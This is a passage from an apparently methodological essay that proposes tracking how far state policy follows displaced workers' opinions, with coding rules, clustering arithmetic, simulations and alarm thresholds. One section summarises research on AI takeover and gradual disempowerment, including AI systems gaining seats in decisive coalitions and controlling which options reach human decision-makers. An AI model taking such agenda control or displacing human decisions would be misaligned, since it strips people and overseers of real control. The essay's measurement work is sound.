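For each proposal, coders should record whether and when it was introduced, passed and funded, and how many people it helped. Wlezien, in *On Policy Responsiveness*, distinguishes policy decisions from the outputs that governments implement and from the outcomes people experience, which can differ substantially from the outputs. A retraining law is a decision, the courses are an output, and the wages of those who finish them are an outcome. A tracker should probably stop at outputs, since outcomes such as wages depend on much besides policy.

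The analyst should estimate β separately for each stage, because in a single score a few hearings could make up for a missing law. The record should count the expiry of a benefit as a change, so that a programme like Trade Adjustment Assistance can't close unnoticed. Two coders should judge each case independently, and recode some old cases every year to check whether their standards have drifted.

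Along with β, the tracker should publish congruence, which measures how often policy matches what the majority wants, because Matsusaka warns that a steep slope doesn't show that a group is well represented. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated support for 39 policies in every state and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched what the majority wanted only half the time. Matsusaka noted in an earlier study of the states that congruence depends only on which side the majority is on, so survey error doesn't affect it unless the error is large enough to flip the majority.

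### Fifty states and 500 proposals

Each period needs 500 contested proposals for a good chance of detecting a total collapse in β, and Congress would take about 15 years to supply that many. If fifty state legislatures each considered five a year, they would supply 500 in two years. An analyst could compare 2027–2028 with 2029–2030, allow two more years for the last proposals to pass, and report in early 2033. The result would apply only to the states, but they run unemployment insurance and much job training.

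The weakness of this plan is that proposals in the same state are not independent. A deadlocked legislature rejects nearly everything, and another passes nearly everything. Statisticians call this clustering, and its approximate cost for a slope is:

Effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ<sub>support</sub> × ρ<sub>outcome</sub>)

N is the number of proposals, here 500, and m is the number from each state, here 10. ρ<sub>support</sub> measures how much more similar the workers' support is for two proposals from the same state than for two from different states. ρ<sub>outcome</sub> measures the same for the proposals' outcomes, after allowing for support. Both usually lie between 0 and 1.

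| Ten proposals from the same state are | ρ<sub>support</sub> × ρ<sub>outcome</sub> | Effective number | Chance of detecting a total collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 500 | 80% |
| Slightly alike | 0.02 | 424 | 73% |
| Mostly on one subject | 0.10 | 263 | 52% |
| All parts of one bill | 1 | 50 | 14% |

In the third row, asking about more proposals in each state would not solve the problem, because the effective number could never exceed 50 / 0.10, or 500. Choosing proposals on different subjects would work better.

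Proposals also cluster across states because legislatures copy one another's bills. Matsusaka's study of the states compared opinion with policy on ten issues in all fifty states, for a total of 500 observations. On seven of the issues, the majority was on the same side in every state, so those observations provide little evidence about whether policy changes when opinion does. If the tracker's 500 proposals were ten bills, each considered in all fifty states, with a ρ<sub>support</sub> of 0.8 and a ρ<sub>outcome</sub> of 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about 102 independent proposals. The chance of detecting a total collapse in responsiveness would be only 24 percent. The same caution applies to Matsusaka's later study, whose 4,192 votes by legislators came from only 33 laws.

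Displaced workers' opinions would also be hard to measure in each state. A panel of 3,125 would include about six Vermonters. Matsusaka's surveys reached too few people in about a third of his cases, so he estimated opinion in those cases from the state's general ideology. Pollsters could instead use a statistical model, as Lax and Phillips did. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) extends such models to several issues at once, which helps when legislators weigh issues against each other. But for a group as small as one state's displaced workers, the estimates would mostly reflect other people's opinions.

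A simpler solution is to ask the whole national panel about the Vermont bill. Vermont's displaced workers may differ from the national average, but if the differences are unrelated to that average, they make β less precise without biasing it toward zero.

The chances in the table are for a regression on displaced workers alone, so its slope includes some of everyone else's influence. Separating displaced workers' influence from everyone else's at a correlation of 0.79 takes a joint model and about 1,325 effective proposals in each period. Collecting that many would take about five years if proposals in the same state are unrelated, and eleven if they are slightly alike. The analyst might therefore know by 2033 that policy no longer follows what displaced workers want. Establishing that they had lost influence and others had not would take until the late 2030s if proposals are unrelated, or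 around 2050 if they are slightly alike.

### A model tested where the truth is known

Before using real data, the analyst should test the model on invented data with known slopes, since neither Gilens's method nor Enns's repairs would pass this test. The invented data should include at least one government that gives displaced workers and everyone else equal weight, one that follows only displaced workers, and one that follows only everyone else.

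The table applies the earlier arithmetic for survey error to a joint model. The ordinary poll reaches 20 displaced workers, and its questions produce a correlation of 0.94 between the groups. The tracker reaches 1,000 displaced workers, and its list lowers the correlation to 0.79. In each pair of numbers, the first is the slope for displaced workers and the second is the slope for everyone else.

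| Government follows | True slopes | Average estimate, ordinary poll | Average estimate, tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.34 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Displaced workers only | 0.40, 0 | 0.11, 0.27 | 0.39, 0.01 |
| Everyone else only | 0, 0.40 | 0, 0.40 | 0, 0.40 |

With the ordinary poll, a government that responded only to displaced workers would appear to give everyone else two and a half times as much weight as it gives them. The tracker's estimates for all three governments would be about right on average. A full simulation would also generate thousands of datasets to show how far a single result can stray from the average, and include a government that stops responding halfway through.

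Simulations can reveal only the problems that the analyst thinks to build in. If Enns had left out the head start that affluent-leaning proposals have in the real data, he would probably have found nothing wrong with Gilens's ten-point cut. The analyst should therefore copy the real list's clustering, lobbying and popularity as closely as possible, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

### Results for every plausible amount of error

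Nobody will know exactly how much survey error remains, so the tracker should publish β for every plausible amount and report a decline only if it appears at every amount in that range. This check would have exposed the weakness in Gilens's joint model early. The two versions of each question would narrow the range, because they measure correlated error directly.

The range has to allow the measurement error to change over time. Suppose the government gives displaced workers a weight of 0.20 in both periods, and their support correlates with everyone else's at 0.79. In the first period the panel's reliability is 0.99, and the joint model gives a slope of about 0.20. Then AI agents that answer at random get into the panel, lowering its reliability to 0.76 and the measured slope to 0.11. An analyst who applied the same correction to both periods would report that responsiveness had nearly halved.

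### Alarm rules and three verdicts

The analyst should announce in advance when the tests will happen and what result would count as a decline. Otherwise they could test every year, or every occupation, until something looked alarming. The rules should allow three verdicts, based on the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in β:

- *Decline*, if the whole interval is below zero for every plausible error correction.
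- *No decline*, if the interval includes zero and rules out a fall of half or more.
- *Cannot tell*, in every other case.

The next table shows how often each verdict would come up in the fifty-state example if proposals in the same state were slightly alike and β started at 0.46. It leaves out the error corrections, which would make "cannot tell" even more common.

| What really happened | Decline | No decline | Cannot tell |
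|---|---|---|---|
| β fell to zero | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| β fell by half | 25% | 2.5% | 72.5% |
| β did not change | 2.5% | 25% | 72.5% |

When nothing had changed, the tracker's result would usually be inconclusive. Returning "no decline" in 80 percent of such cases would take about 2,000 effective proposals in each period, four times as many as detecting a total collapse. Funders may find this frustrating, but the usual alternative, reporting "no statistically significant change", would give false reassurance in three quarters of the cases where β had fallen by half.

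If the system shows that policy has become less responsive, the analyst should investigate why. The analyst would check for a change of the party in power or a deadlock, and could use the experiments and the studies of local job losses to look for a cause.

### What existing efforts measure

Several projects already track AI's effects on people's power or livelihoods, but none of them measures whether policy follows what a group wants.

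*Tracking AI Influence*, a dashboard about gradual disempowerment, gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, on the forum LessWrong, collects news, including what one commentator sees as an attempt to intimidate politicians out of regulating AI. Such news may later help explain a fall in β, but it can't show that β has fallen.

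Measuring AI's spread alone can't show whether people are losing power, because they can gain or lose it as they use AI more. β for displaced workers could stay the same while AI's share of the economy doubled, or collapse while that share barely moved. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a world in which everyone uses AI to write all their code. These people aren't necessarily disempowered, and many would be pleased with the AI's work. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with users.

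The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, launched a dashboard in July 2026 that estimates the wages each state loses from job cuts that employers attribute to AI. The center's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) acknowledges that the dashboard does not account for new jobs created by AI or people who find other work. Because the dashboard measures harm, a state that generously supported its laid-off workers would look the same as one that ignored them.

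The most developed alternative is *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to study decisive coalitions, which are sets of members who can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member to settle the decision.

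In a committee of five that decides by majority, for example, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them. If AI systems replace two of the members, a minimal coalition still has three members, but only one of the ten is entirely human, while six include one AI and three include two. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. The worst case in their model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything, which they treat as the point of no return.

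They describe three ways this can happen: humans can lose their places in decisions, AI systems can gain places, or AI systems can control which options reach the humans. The third is a version of agenda control, which the tracker's list of unconsidered proposals could help detect. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making.

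The RAND measures track who makes decisions, while β tracks whose wishes the decisions follow. A legislature of a hundred humans and no AI systems would score perfectly on the RAND measures even if it ignored every displaced worker. A benefits office run by an AI system could score badly on them and still give the workers what they asked for. Kulveit and colleagues worry both that humans could stop making the decisions and that decisions could stop following human wishes, so the two approaches complement each other.

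### Objections to tracking

The cost is modest by government standards. Four interviews a year with each panel member at $50 each, which is a guess, would cost $1.25 million, less than 3 percent of the $47 million that Congress voted in 2026 for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Coding the outcomes in fifty states would add to the cost, possibly doubling it.

Someone will suggest having a language model answer as displaced workers would, to save money. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a way to check such substitutes for votes, but not for policy opinions. The method has a model cast a Democratic or Republican vote for each survey respondent, then compares each group's results with the votes its members reported. It counts a group as misrepresented if the error is too large to be chance.

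With only 20 displaced workers in the sample and a model that gets three in ten individual votes wrong, an analyst would notice only errors larger than about 23 points. Catching smaller errors takes a large sample of real displaced workers, and an analyst who had one wouldn't need the model. A model trained on older surveys would also probably miss a change in what people want after losing their work, which is what the tracker most needs to measure.

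Officials who knew the list could also game the tracker by passing popular proposals without funding them. Suppose a state passes 42 percent of the proposals that 80 percent of displaced workers favour and 18 percent of those that 20 percent favour, but funds only 15 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second. β is 0.40 for laws and 0.05 for funded programmes, so the graded record would reveal the gaming. Keeping the list secret until the outcomes were known would help too. Thousands of panel members would see parts of it, but each would see only 80 of the year's 250 proposals. Officials who did fund the proposals wouldn't be gaming the tracker, but they might neglect proposals that weren't on the list, so the analyst should change it every year.

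A harder problem is that AI may influence what displaced workers want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models someone who relies on an AI's advice. It measures the person's loss against the goals they had before the advice began, and leaves for future work the possibility that the advice changes those goals.

The tracker could do something similar by keeping each member's first answers. Suppose that in 2027, 70 percent of displaced workers want longer unemployment benefits and the state refuses. By 2029, after many of them have asked chatbots whether the state can afford it, only 45 percent still want longer benefits. The refusal goes against what most of them wanted in 2027 but matches what most want in 2029. Estimating β with each set of answers would show that opinions had moved, but not whether the cause was AI, a good argument or a new job.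 Comparing heavy and light chatbot users would be a weak test, because the two groups differ in other ways.

The last objection is that false alarms do harm. Enns thinks headlines about politicians ignoring ordinary people may have discouraged some from voting and increased support for populist candidates. He cites research on disillusionment and turnout but didn't measure the headlines' effect. The danger is probably greater for displaced workers, since exposed workers already vote less. If a false alarm persuaded more of them not to vote, politicians would have less reason to respond to them, and the false alarm could become true.

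Under the rules above, a tracker that tested every two years would have about a 12 percent chance of at least one false "decline" in ten years. Testing at the 0.5 percent level would reduce that to about 1 percent, but the chance of catching a total collapse in any one test would fall from 73 to about 40 percent. If the tracker missed a real collapse, the workers would keep losing influence while nobody investigated. As a compromise, the tracker could keep the looser threshold for starting an investigation and use the stricter one for announcing a decline publicly.
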